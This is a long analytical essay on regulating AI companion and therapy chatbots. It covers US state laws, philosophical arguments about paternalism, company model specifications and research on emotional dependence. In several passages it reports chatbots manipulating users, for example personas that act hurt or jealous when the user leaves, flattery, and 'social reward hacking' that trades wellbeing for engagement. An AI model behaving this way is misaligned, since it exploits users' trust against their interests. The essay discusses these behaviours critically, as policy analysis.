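The states have moved faster than the federal government. The Future of Privacy Forum counted nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026 (*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). A survey published by an app maker, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), found six states with laws aimed specifically at AI therapy or mental health chatbots as of late October, and no federal statute.

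Illinois passed the strictest law, in force since August 2025. It bars anyone from offering therapy, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Clinicians may use AI for scheduling, billing and records, but they must review any treatment plan AI generates and may not use AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Rhode Island copied most of the law's structure in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month.

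Nevada bars companies from implying that their AI system is a therapist or doctor, and from offering one "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Tennessee bars only the advertising of AI as a qualified mental health professional. Utah allows mental health chatbots, but they must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users type or use it to target advertisements.

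California considered joining the stricter states through SB 903, a bill that would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy and regulated AI in formal mental health care (Ibarra, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026).

Counts of these laws vary. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, leaves out Utah and adds Colorado and Maine. Ruder also counts Tennessee, but its rule is about advertising, so "ban" is too strong a word. The counts may differ partly because Moen covered only laws available from an official source.

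The bans on false credentials are the easiest of these rules to defend. A user who believes a licensed psychologist is answering has not made an informed choice, so correcting that belief is soft paternalism at most. Stopping an adult from using an accurately described therapy chatbot requires a stronger justification, such as evidence that it is unsafe.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A therapist works towards goals and is no longer needed if the work goes well. Ruth has no treatment goals, and people don't expect a friend to leave when they cheer up. If her companion followed Standard 10.10, it would have to leave once she no longer needed it, which would punish her for feeling better.

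A therapist also has a licence that a board can revoke, and colleagues to consult about a difficult client. Barnett and Coffman advise getting a second or even a third opinion on when to end treatment. A companion app has no licence or colleagues, but the company could have clinicians review difficult cases and let outside auditors inspect its records, and the lack of such checks is a reason to demand them. An endpoint would be harder to add, because many people want a companion that will stay.

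Strict rules could also leave some people worse off. According to the association's advisory, people avoid clinics for reasons that include cost, shame, mistrust of health systems and a wish to solve their problems alone, and a chatbot may be the only private outlet for some young people in unsafe homes.

Some companies have blocked users in Illinois from signing up for therapy products, according to Data & Society researchers writing in Undark, but people there can still open ChatGPT. The favourable studies in the association's advisory are of tools designed for mental health. According to the advisory, the research on general-purpose chatbots is too weak for strong conclusions. A law that removes purpose-built products but leaves general ones may therefore push people towards the option with less evidence behind it, though it is unclear how many switch.

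The ethics code is more flexible about this than the laws modelled on it. Where no suitable service exists, a psychologist with closely related training may treat someone outside their usual competence if they make a reasonable effort to learn what the work requires. In an emergency, a psychologist without the training may help until the emergency ends or proper services become available. Both exceptions exist so that people don't go without care. Because they apply to trained professionals, they don't excuse a careless company, but they are a reason against any rule that assumes no help is always safer than imperfect help.

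### Duties that follow the conversation

An article in Undark proposes that a chatbot in an emotionally sensitive exchange should meet basic obligations, whether or not anyone calls the exchange therapy. When a user shows signs of psychosis or self-harm, the chatbot should stop echoing delusions and direct the person to human support. The company should log what risk the system detected, what it tried and where it failed, so that independent reviewers can fix the gaps. The company should not train models on private, high-risk conversations without consent that the user can later withdraw.

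Some American laws already apply this view to companion chatbots. Moen counts twelve such laws in eleven states. They require a notice that the user is talking to an AI and a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services, and they cover products that are not sold as therapy.

Critics can object that "emotionally sensitive" is as vague as China's "continuing emotional interaction", and it is if a regulator has to classify a whole product. But each duty can have its own trigger. A statement about suicide can trigger referral, and a claim to treat depression can trigger clinical testing. Confidentiality and notice before closure can apply to any service that stores intimate conversations over months, because these duties rest on the trust and power that Barnett and Coffman describe, not on treatment. Regulators would still face borderline cases, but fewer would require them to decide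 whether a friendly chatbot counts as a therapist.

Ruth would get privacy, fair notice if the app closed, and a companion that didn't exploit what she confided to sell her things. She would not have to accept an assessment or a treatment plan to talk to it. If she asked one night whether she might be depressed, the chatbot would have to handle that question to a clinical standard, but it could go back to keeping her company the next evening.

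## The view that adults should be free to keep the companion they choose

Ruth might welcome privacy and fair notice but still think nobody else should decide how she spends her evenings. People who defend that position hold that adults may form attachments others find foolish, just as they may marry badly or give up a career for a hobby, and that their own good is not a sufficient reason for a government to stop them. They can hold this view without believing that companions are good for most users.

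### Why some users and therapists defend companions

TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* describes how its writer's view of AI companions softened after she spoke to Mimi, who has a relationship with a ChatGPT companion and feels it has helped her enormously. The writer used to think companions were simply dystopian, and she still thinks they are a bad idea for most people. These opinions are consistent, because whether something is wise is a separate question from whether an adult may do it.

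She also interviewed Amy Sutton, a British therapist, who said that feeling listened to and not judged can matter a great deal to people, even if only a machine is listening. Sutton thinks AI fills a vital gap for people whom others have repeatedly failed or who can't get suitable human services, and that it may let them practise being vulnerable before they risk it with another person.

Comfort from a chatbot can be real even if the machine doesn't care, because comfort is a state of the person who feels it. Someone who stops crying and gets to sleep has been comforted, whatever the cause. Being cared for requires somebody who cares, so a user who believes the companion loves her may be wrong, but she may well be right if she believes only that talking to it helps her through the night. The comfort also doesn't seem to depend on a mistaken belief. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy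 school at Cambridge, observes that people may know they are talking to code without that changing the experience.

For some people the realistic alternative to a companion is no company at all. Zhang (2026) argues in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* that policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek comfort, instead of dealing only with the surface of AI misuse. Sutton warns that banning apps that relieve loneliness "may just push the issue elsewhere". UTS (2026) reports a Tencent Research Institute survey of Chinese adults aged 18 to 40, which found that 56% turn to AI in situations that are "difficult to talk about". Tencent has itself offered companion personas, and the survey doesn't show how many people would be left alone without them, since people who can't raise a subject with friends may still have friends.

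Therapists don't all agree. Davies (2026), in *‘This is like being told the date of my lover’s death’*, reports that professional therapists think China's restrictions are for the best, and Sutton herself wants more regulation, provided it also deals with the causes of loneliness. The argument from a lack of alternatives also gives little support to Ruth's claim to be left alone, because she has friends, so her claim has to rest on something other than need.

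### Mill's argument

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force or the pressure of public opinion against an adult only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Mill thought ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do, and that the public will probably interfere wrongly when it interferes in purely personal conduct. He also thought that choosing one's own way of life is part of living well, and that people find out which ways of life are good partly by trying unusual ones.

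The argument that people know their own lives better than a regulator does is strong in the case of companions. Ruth remembers what her evenings were like before she had the app, while a regulator knows, at most, how many hours she spends on it.

Harm to others limits this freedom, but only when someone fails in a duty to them. In Mill's example, a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his family deserves blame for failing them, not for the extravagance. Likewise, a father who ignores his children every evening to talk to a chatbot is to blame for neglecting them, just as he would be if he spent the time fishing. Ruth's friends may miss her, but she has no duty to spend her evenings with them.

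Mill thought people should care how others live, so in his view anyone may argue with Ruth or beg her to come out on Friday. He also accepted compulsory warnings, writing that a law requiring a label on poison takes away no freedom, because no buyer could want to remain ignorant of what is in the bottle. This supports telling every user once, clearly, that a companion is software. It gives much less support to telling Ruth again every evening, even if the reminder would only irritate her a little.

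### Feinberg's test of voluntariness

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the argument in *Harm to Self* (1986). He compared an adult's authority over her own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. A foreign power may not invade a country just because it would govern better. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism, under which the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially involuntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is.

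Ignorance, pressure, manipulation, compulsion, exhaustion and passing emotional turmoil can all make a choice less voluntary. Because hardly any choice is perfectly voluntary, Feinberg set a standard that rises with the size of the risk and with how hard the result is to reverse. The standard is rather low for someone opening a companion app for another evening and extremely high for someone about to take their own life, where a few minutes' delay does little harm if the choice turns out to be voluntary after all.

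The view therefore allows interference in four cases. The first is when the user is a child, because children don't yet have the judgement that adult freedom presupposes, and Mill explicitly excluded them. The second is an emergency, when a chatbot may interrupt a suicidal user to offer a crisis line, or a company may pause a conversation to find out what is happening. The third is deception, whether the user thinks a human is typing or believes a persona's claim that it will suffer if she deletes it. The fourth is when a user can't stop, even after repeatedly deleting the app.

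Interference should fix only what makes the user's choice less than voluntary. A deceived user needs to be told the truth, and a compulsive user might be helped by a lock that she sets in the afternoon and can't undo until morning. Neither problem alone justifies deleting the persona.

A law can also restrict an adult's choice by punishing only the seller. For example, a legislature might ban companies from selling romantic personas because they are bad for buyers. Feinberg treated such rules as paternalism towards the buyer, and he thought they needed the same justification as a rule that punished the buyer directly.

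### What four American states require

Of the laws passed so far, American companion laws come closest to this view, because they mostly leave adults' relationships alone and address suicide, disclosure and minors. New York passed the first, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (State of New York, 2025), and California followed with *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025). Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) and Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) were both signed in March 2026. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes these two as a next generation that extends to how companies maximise engagement.

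| State and start date | When adults must be told it is AI | Extra rules for minors | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 5 November 2025 | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours of continued use | None | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California, 1 January 2026 | Only where a reasonable person would take it for a human | AI notice; break reminder every three hours; measures against sexual material | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
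| Washington, 1 January 2027 | At the start and every three hours | Hourly notices; measures against sexual content, romantic bonds and manipulative techniques | State consumer protection act |
| Oregon, 1 January 2027 | Only where a reasonable person would take it for a human | Break reminder every three hours; measures against sexual content, simulated romance, emotional dependence on the user, guilt and reward schedules | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

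All four states require a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which must at least refer them to a crisis service. Washington's protocol must also cover eating disorders. Only Oregon requires companies to use clinical best practice to decide how the companion responds when a user keeps talking about suicide after receiving the hotline number. California, Washington and Oregon also require companies to report how many crisis referrals they make, but that number doesn't show whether anyone called.

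Ruth would notice little of this. In New York or Washington, she would see a notice when she started and another if she reached three hours. In California or Oregon, she might see none if the product is clearly software. None of the four laws limits her hours or stops the companion from playing her husband.

Washington's law does restrict one informed choice. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human or producing anything that conflicts with the notice. This protects confused users from a persona that contradicts the notice. But it may also apply to an adult who knows her companion isn't human and asks it to play a human sailor in a story. The notice at the start has already prevented any deception, so on Feinberg's view the state has no good reason to interfere with the story. Oregon limits its similar rule to minors.

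The four laws also define companions differently. In New York and Oregon, a chatbot counts as a companion only if, among other things, it asks unprompted questions about emotional matters, so an assistant that only answers may not qualify. California covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with some exceptions, a definition more likely to include ChatGPT. According to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska go further and cover any publicly available AI service that mainly simulates human conversation. Most people who seek emotional support from chatbots use general assistants, so the broader definitions protect far more of them.

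### Why the laws focus on minors

Washington's legislature found that companions "may offer benefits, such as accessible emotional support and engagement". But politics explains much of the attention these laws give to children, so they are not strong evidence that legislators share Mill's view of adult freedom. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), notes that a White House order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but exempted child safety. Several states concentrated on minors for that reason.

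The US Constitution may also protect adults' choice of companion. The First Amendment covers the right to listen as well as to speak, and JCOTS reports a debate over whether this protection could limit rules on chatbot design. No court had settled the question when its report appeared in August 2026.

JCOTS also found documented emotional harms among both adults and minors, so being over 18 doesn't keep people from getting hurt. Defenders of adult choice can accept this and still draw the line at adulthood, because they believe adults are entitled to take risks with their own lives.

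### Newer state laws and federal bills

State legislatures have moved quickly, though counts of states with chatbot laws vary with the date and the definition. Eichen and Leong counted 11 in June 2026, MultiState counted 12 around then in *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), and JCOTS counted 16 by the end of July. But Arizona's governor vetoed a companion bill in June. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to restrict minors' access to companions, writing that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them from using it.

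Newsom signed a stricter law for minors, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents campaigned for it. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. Companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could be liable if they fail to act. OpenAI supported the law. Imposing a time limit on Ruth would be hard paternalism, but Mill's principle does not apply to minors.

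Congress had passed no chatbot law when JCOTS reported. The House had passed the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to give minors crisis resources and break reminders. Another bill, the GUARD Act, would bar minors from AI companions and make every companion user open an account and verify their age. Adults would lose some privacy, because the company that stores their most intimate conversations would also have to check their age. That check alone might deter a married man who talks to a chatbot about his doubts over his sexuality.

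In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the safety of chatbots acting as companions. Nearly a year later, according to Just Security, the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

### Does a company owe its users continuity?

Some defenders of companions go further and say that a company that has let people build relationships on its product can't simply take them away. Some of them think the company only has to give notice and let users copy their data. Others, including users who wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, think it has to keep the old version running.

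Mill's principle doesn't establish such a duty, because it gives people a right against interference, and a company that stops selling a product hasn't forced its customers to do anything. A bakery can close without asking its customers. Users' reliance on the company is a better basis. A companion company invites people to confide in it every day, often charges them for it, and knows that losing the persona will hurt them. Its users can't buy the same persona from a competitor, whereas a bakery's customers can usually buy bread elsewhere. Just Security describes Chinese users who had spent years training personas to speak like a dead relative or partner, then got ten days' notice of the closure.

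Advance notice is the easiest part to defend. It costs a solvent company little and gives users time to save what they want, tell someone what is happening and find other companionship. Ten days seems short for a relationship of two years. A company that discovers its model is encouraging suicide should be able to act the same day, and one that has run out of money may not be able to keep its servers running. These cases justify exceptions, but most closures and model changes are planned well ahead. None of the four American laws requires any notice.

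Export is nearly as cheap, but its usefulness depends on what the company includes. A transcript preserves the conversation history. If the company adds the persona's description and saved memories, the user can load them into another chatbot and rebuild something similar. The new version probably won't sound quite the same, because much of a persona's manner comes from the underlying model.

A duty to provide continued access is much harder to justify. Old models need computers and staff, and they keep their faults, including the sycophancy that a company may have replaced them to fix. If the company released the model for people to run at home, no operator would be there to maintain the crisis protocol that all four states require. A duty to run the old and new versions side by side for a few months, at a price that covers the cost, seems more reasonable. Users could then find out whether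 the new version suits them before they lose the old one.

When a government forces the closure, a company can't owe its users continued service. The government has chosen the deadline, and if it thinks the attachments are strong enough to be dangerous, it has good reason to expect that ending them abruptly will hurt users.

### What if the product has shaped the preference?

Ruth says she wants to keep her companion, but the company may have created the preference that everyone is asked to respect. For a year the companion has flattered her and remembered everything she told it, and it may have acted hurt when she tried to leave. Sutton, who defends the comfort companions give, also says that most AI tools do nothing to help users move on and are "designed to keep users coming back for more".

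Mill considered a similar problem with gambling houses, asking whether society may punish people who make a living by encouraging gambling if people are free to gamble. He saw considerable force in the argument that society may restrain people whose advice is not disinterested, but he declined to settle the question. He did hold that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because doing so gives up all later freedom. Ruth's evenings are nothing like slavery so long as she could stop next week, though a user who can't stop is somewhat closer to it.

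A first reply is that influence alone can't disqualify a choice, because every preference is influenced by something. Parents, advertisers and first loves all affect what people want, and few people think an adult's religion is involuntary because she was brought up in it. The philosopher John Christman proposed a more useful test in a 1991 article on autonomy and personal history. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted the way it developed had she paid attention to the process, and if nothing was impairing her ability to reflect on it.

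The company could help Ruth apply this test by telling her which features it added to bring users back and what it learned from testing them. She might not mind, as people often don't when they learn how supermarkets arrange their shelves, or she might be furious that the company made the persona act sad at bedtime to keep her online.

Attachment may distort her answer, since it gives her a motive to excuse the companion. A week without it, or with a version that doesn't plead with her, would give her better evidence. Even then, missing it would prove little, because people also miss their husbands when they're apart. Feinberg's argument would justify imposing a short pause on a particular user if there were good reason to doubt that she was choosing freely, but not on every adult who likes a chatbot.

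Manipulation by an app is a better reason to restrict the app than to restrict the adult using it. American laws protect adults less than this view demands. Washington and Oregon both restrict messages that make users feel guilty for leaving, but only when the user is a minor. An adult's choice to stay is also less voluntary if the app pressures her when she tries to leave. Existing law on deceptive trade practices may cover some of these tactics, but a clear rule for all ages would be better. JCOTS recommends a rule that leaving a chat or deleting an account must never be harder than staying.

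JCOTS also suggests that chatbots start with limited flattery, no emulated empathy and no romantic or sexual conversation, and that adults with accounts be free to switch such features on. A woman who turns on romance after reading what it does has chosen it more clearly than one whose homework helper gradually became romantic. But the default version might give little comfort to a frightened person who never finds the settings. It would be enough to make romance opt-in and leave ordinary warmth on by default.

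An attachment that the company's tricks helped to form won't end when the tricks stop. Taking the companion away wouldn't end it either, and would make the user suffer for what the company did. Defenders of this view would tell the user what happened, help her cut down if she wants to, and otherwise let her decide. They accept that some people will choose badly, as they do with marriage. If Ruth learns what the company did, takes a week off from the companion and then goes back to it, they would leave her alone, even if her friendships fade and she regrets it at sixty.

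## The view that a chatbot should behave like an honest friend

A good friend would probably tell Ruth that nobody had seen her for a month and ask whether something was wrong. The friend probably wouldn't take her companion away, and would keep answering her calls whatever she answered. Some ethicists and AI companies want chatbots to treat people roughly this way. Such a chatbot would stay available and warm, tell users the truth, take an interest in the other people in their lives, and do nothing to make itself harder to give up.

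Under this view, Ruth could still talk to the chatbot for three hours a night, which a strict limit on attachment would prevent. But a chatbot that only pleased her would not meet the standard of an honest friend, even if she had knowingly chosen it and wanted nothing else.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, included a rule called "Respect real-world ties". It barred the assistant from entering any relationship that undermined a user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful relationships with people. OpenAI placed the rule at "root" level, so neither a user nor a developer who built a companion app on the model could switch it off.

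The examples show how much warmth OpenAI would allow. If a user said she was lonely tonight, the model could sympathise and offer to talk about it or about something else, but it could not say that it wished it were there to hold her or that talking to her made it so happy. If a user wanted to give up on friends who never understood him, it could suggest telling them how he felt, but it could not invite him to rely on it instead. If a user asked whether it was all right to have romantic feelings for the model, it would say yes, provided the feelings didn't affect his real-life relationships or make him withdraw from what mattered to him.

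In the same edition, OpenAI told the model never to "change or quit the conversation" when a user was discussing mental health. The violations it listed included a reply to a suicidal user that said the model wasn't a therapist, told the user to find one and gave a hotline number. A model that followed this guidance would refer people to help and keep talking to them.

OpenAI has since added principles for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). It published the current edition of the Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including honesty, human agency and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the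 circumstances of those affected. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this edition similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. He thinks OpenAI made a mistake in dropping a section headed "love humanity", which it had classed as style guidance.

The new edition is more useful on paternalism than the old examples. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think again, and to raise these points with her. But the model may not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". So a chatbot could remark that Ruth hasn't mentioned her friends lately and ask whether that bothers her, but it could not conclude that she would, on reflection, choose to log off at nine and then give dull replies after nine to get her to leave.

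Anthropic relies more openly on the comparison with a friend. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company wrote that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. People return to such a person because they benefit from it, not because they feel compelled to. Anthropic accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic also considers moralising and paternalism disrespectful, and a user can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help if there are no signs of risk.

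Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier for outsiders to check, since anyone can search a chatbot's replies for a banned phrase such as "I missed you". A caring disposition, if training can produce one, would also guard against manipulative phrases that nobody thought to ban, but it would be much harder for an auditor to verify.

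Published rules also show only what a company wants. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. On the same day, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance and reported that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80%. Like SHIELD's results, this figure measures replies, not whether anyone became dependent.

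Outside researchers can test for the same behaviour. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026) uses a language model to label chatbots' replies. Some labels mark replies that reinforce companionship, for instance by flattering the user or presenting the AI as better than people. Others mark replies that keep boundaries, such as recommending human support or refusing a human-like role. A chatbot that behaved like an honest friend would not score perfectly on this scale, because it should recommend other people quite often but has no reason to refuse every human-like role. A chatbot could also score highly for boundaries just by being cold.

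### What makes a relationship with a chatbot appropriate

The companies' rules resemble an argument that Manzini, Keeling and colleagues made in *The Code That Binds Us* in 2024. Most of the team worked at Google, which sells AI assistants. They looked for minimum requirements for a relationship between a person and an AI assistant, rather than an ideal, and wanted to leave people free to decide what kind of relationship, if any, they would like beyond that.

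They took four values from ethical writing about human relationships. Benefit is the most basic. A relationship need not always do a person good, but if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, there is a presumption against it. Flourishing concerns whether, over the longer term, the relationship leaves people room to become who they want to be. Autonomy requires that people act on their own motives and are able to consent, and that their consent is informed and uncoerced. Care is a commitment to meet another's needs, and whoever has more power has the greater responsibility to do so.

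Ruth's companion seems to pass the test of benefit, since she feels less lonely. It is unclear whether it helps her flourish, because her friendships are weakening and no one knows why. Whether the relationship respects her autonomy depends on whether the app pressures her to stay. The requirement of care applies mostly to the company because, as the researchers acknowledge, if caring involves feeling concern for someone, an assistant can only simulate it.

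Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers never intentionally design an assistant to create emotional dependence, for example by having it claim to have missed the user. They want developers to explore tests for dependence, and they suggest a possible template in therapists' professional norms, which combine friendliness with some emotional distance. They also doubt that accepting terms and conditions on the first day is enough consent for a relationship that may develop over years. A company could ask for consent again after six months, when the user would better understand what they were agreeing to.

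They object to building only products that serve immediate wants, because people who would like something better for them in the long run then can't get it. They don't think every user should want an assistant that improves them. Few people would keep a human friend who treated each conversation as a chance for personal growth, and Ruth may reasonably want to spend an evening talking about television.

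That objection depends on a distinction between revealed and ideal preferences. Revealed preferences are those people show by what they click, buy or rate highly. Ideal preferences are those they would have if they were fully informed and had time to think clearly. Developers usually train on something close to revealed preferences because these are much easier to record. If Ruth gives a flattering reply a thumbs up, the company has a data point, but it would have to ask her to learn what she thinks, on reflection, of a year of flattery.

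*Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025) develops the problem further. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, worked on both papers. AI alignment usually means getting a system to do what people want, and the simplest versions treat those wants as fixed. In a long relationship, the system and the user influence each other, so the system partly creates the wants its makers use to judge it. Socioaffective alignment concerns how the system behaves within that relationship and whether it supports the person's basic psychological needs.

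Suppose that when Ruth installed the app, she would have rated an evening with friends 8 out of 10 and an evening with the companion 6. After a year of conversations in which the companion never disagreed with her or cancelled, she rates friends 5 and the companion 8. She now chooses the companion and is as satisfied as she was before. A company that looks only at her current ratings will count this as a success, even though by her original ratings she has replaced evenings she rated 8 with evenings she rated 6.

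Her original ratings aren't automatically the right ones. Ruth may have discovered that her friends were unkind, or that she prefers quiet evenings. She could judge better if she knew how her tastes had changed and which features of the app had contributed, much as Christman's test of autonomy requires. If she still preferred the companion after thinking about this, the system would be serving a preference she endorses, but if she were dismayed, it would have been satisfying a want it had helped create against her interests. Kirk and colleagues call one version of this "social reward hacking", using social cues to win short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing.

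Nobody can observe what Ruth would think under ideal conditions, so a company that wanted to keep her as a customer could claim that she would endorse the relationship, and an official who disliked companion chatbots could claim the opposite. Asking her is the best safeguard, though an imperfect one.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an analysis of 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions for their potential to disempower users, for instance by moving their actions away from their own values. Among conversations that users had submitted as feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential seemed to rise over time, but that may only be because different people were sending feedback. The analysis rated potential because a transcript rarely shows what a user did next or whether she was glad of it.

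### How design can limit attachment without an ending

A company can weaken some causes of dependence without removing the companion. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, September 2026) sets out how, using a framework based on what teenagers wrote about companions on Reddit. The researchers collected 895,600 posts, used a language model to find posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, and analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 of those posts.

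They argue that three features together make a chatbot feel like a partner in a relationship: it replies to what the user has just said, it remembers their shared past, and it has a persona that seems to be someone. They apply four principles, known as CARE, to each feature. Under these principles, designers should serve users' differing needs, recognise when a feature deepens attachment, make the chatbot warm without misleading users, and make leaving easy. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) had proposed the principles in a smaller study of 318 posts, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*.

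| Feature | What it gives the user | How it can deepen attachment | What designers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | Comfort at once, and a place to rehearse hard conversations | Reassurance becomes easier to get from the chatbot than from a person | Let conversations end naturally; don't use emotion to prolong them |
| Memory | A shared history that needs no retelling | The companion comes to seem irreplaceable | Let users inspect, correct, delete and transfer what it stores |
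| Persona | A recognisable character | The user feels responsible for its apparent feelings | No jealousy, neediness or distress when the user leaves |

The posts support the rule on personas most strongly. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real. Another described a character that acted upset whenever the user planned to be away. Most users would lose very little if personas stopped acting hurt, because a persona could still be affectionate, remember a birthday and say goodnight.

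Natural stopping points are harder to design. A conversation reaches one when the user has said what she came to say and the reply leaves her nothing to answer. Many chatbots end their replies with a question, so the user has to leave it unanswered to go. Even well-meaning designers can easily build in this habit. Three of OpenAI's four approved replies under "Respect real-world ties" end with a question. Each is a sensible thing to ask a lonely or unhappy person, but a chatbot that asked one after every reply would leave the user no natural place to stop. It would be better to ask only when the answer will affect the help the chatbot gives.

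The American Psychological Association's advice to limit memory has a drawback here too, since a companion with no memory couldn't notice that Ruth used to talk about her friend Dana every week and hasn't mentioned her since March. Namvarpour and colleagues would leave the choice to the user, who could delete a sensitive disclosure and keep the rest, or reset the relationship. This respects adults who want a companion that remembers them. But it may do little for the most dependent users, who least want to delete anything, and the researchers warn that greater ownership might intensify attachment.

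To enforce these limits, they propose a "companion harness", software that surrounds the language model. It would select which memories reach the model, check each draft reply for behaviour such as simulated jealousy, and let the user pause the relationship without losing it. SHIELD, the checker that Ben-Zion and colleagues built, could be one component. The team proposing the harness has not yet tested whether it would work or do any good, and suggests comparing the same companion with and without it.

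The evidence behind the framework is also limited. The search favoured posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so it can't show how common these problems are, and the researchers inferred the writers' ages from the text. Adults may react less strongly than teenagers to a persona's apparent feelings. Still, a company doesn't need to know exactly how common these problems are before it stops a persona from acting hurt when a user goes on a date.

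A chatbot can also directly help users with their other relationships. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 Americans aged 20 to 25 to design chatbots for situations such as a quarrel or a painful disclosure. One man had told an AI how someone close to him usually reacted to important conversations, and asked for wording that wouldn't provoke them and a way to withdraw if the conversation went badly. The researchers conclude that chatbots should give people material they can use with others and should strengthen their ability to cope on their own.

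These designs are attractive, but the study can't show that lonely people would choose them. The disclosure scenario specified that the user had come to the chatbot "not to be comforted in their place", meaning in place of the people close to them, so participants were designing a helper for human relationships from the start. Ruth might want comfort from the chatbot and have no interest in rehearsing a call to Dana.

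### Where the comparison with friendship breaks down

A chatbot doesn't have the needs of a friend like Dana, who gets tired, worries about her father and minds when Ruth cancels. Manzini and colleagues assume that an AI assistant has no will or emotions, and point out that a user's anger, disappointment or loss of trust therefore can't restrain it as they might restrain a person. The relationship also requires nothing of Ruth. She never has to help the chatbot, and she can be rude to it every night and it will respond just as patiently the next day.

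A company could have the persona pretend to get tired at eleven or take offence at an insult. That might teach Ruth something about other people's limits, but it would be dishonest, and it would bring back the displays that made teenagers feel guilty. An honest chatbot can still disagree with her by suggesting that Dana had a point and that cancelling twice in a week probably hurt her, without claiming to be hurt itself. Experiments on sycophancy have begun to test whether users benefit from such disagreement.

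Some researchers think comparing a chatbot to a friend is a mistake. Maurich Novelli and colleagues call it "conceptually misleading" to treat chatbots as social entities, and think it may put vulnerable people at particular risk. Their objection is strong against an app that advertises itself as a friend who will always love you, but weaker against developers using friendship as a standard. A company can ask whether a decent friend would send a particular message without having the chatbot call itself a friend.

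The company's interests are a more serious problem. If the chatbot persuades Ruth to confront Dana and the friendship ends, the chatbot loses nothing and the company may gain a more devoted customer. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to optimise for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good. But if a friend earned a commission every time Ruth stayed in, she would be entitled to know, however good the friend's intentions. By the same standard, an honest chatbot should tell users how the company makes money from their conversations, and when the company plans to change or retire the persona.

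Encouraging other relationships can also become an agenda. OpenAI's 2025 Spec barred the assistant from steering users to pursue its own agenda, but required it to support their connections to other people. The two rules are compatible if the chatbot raises the subject and then accepts the answer. If Ruth says she has outgrown her friends, it should believe her, and perhaps ask again in a few months. Asking every night would be nagging, and if a user's family is violent, advice to reconnect with them could be dangerous.

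Gentle suggestions may not change what users do. Ruth might agree that she ought to ring Dana, feel better for having said so, and still talk to her companion until midnight. The suggestion could make it easier to stay, by reassuring her that the companion supports her friendships. In the smaller Reddit study, teenagers described cutting down when they recognised that the chatbot was harming them, when they became involved in offline life again, or when the platform imposed restrictions they disliked. A chatbot that behaves like an honest friend might help someone recognise the harm, but the posts don't show that a chatbot's advice led to that recognition. People who hold this view want to avoid restrictions.

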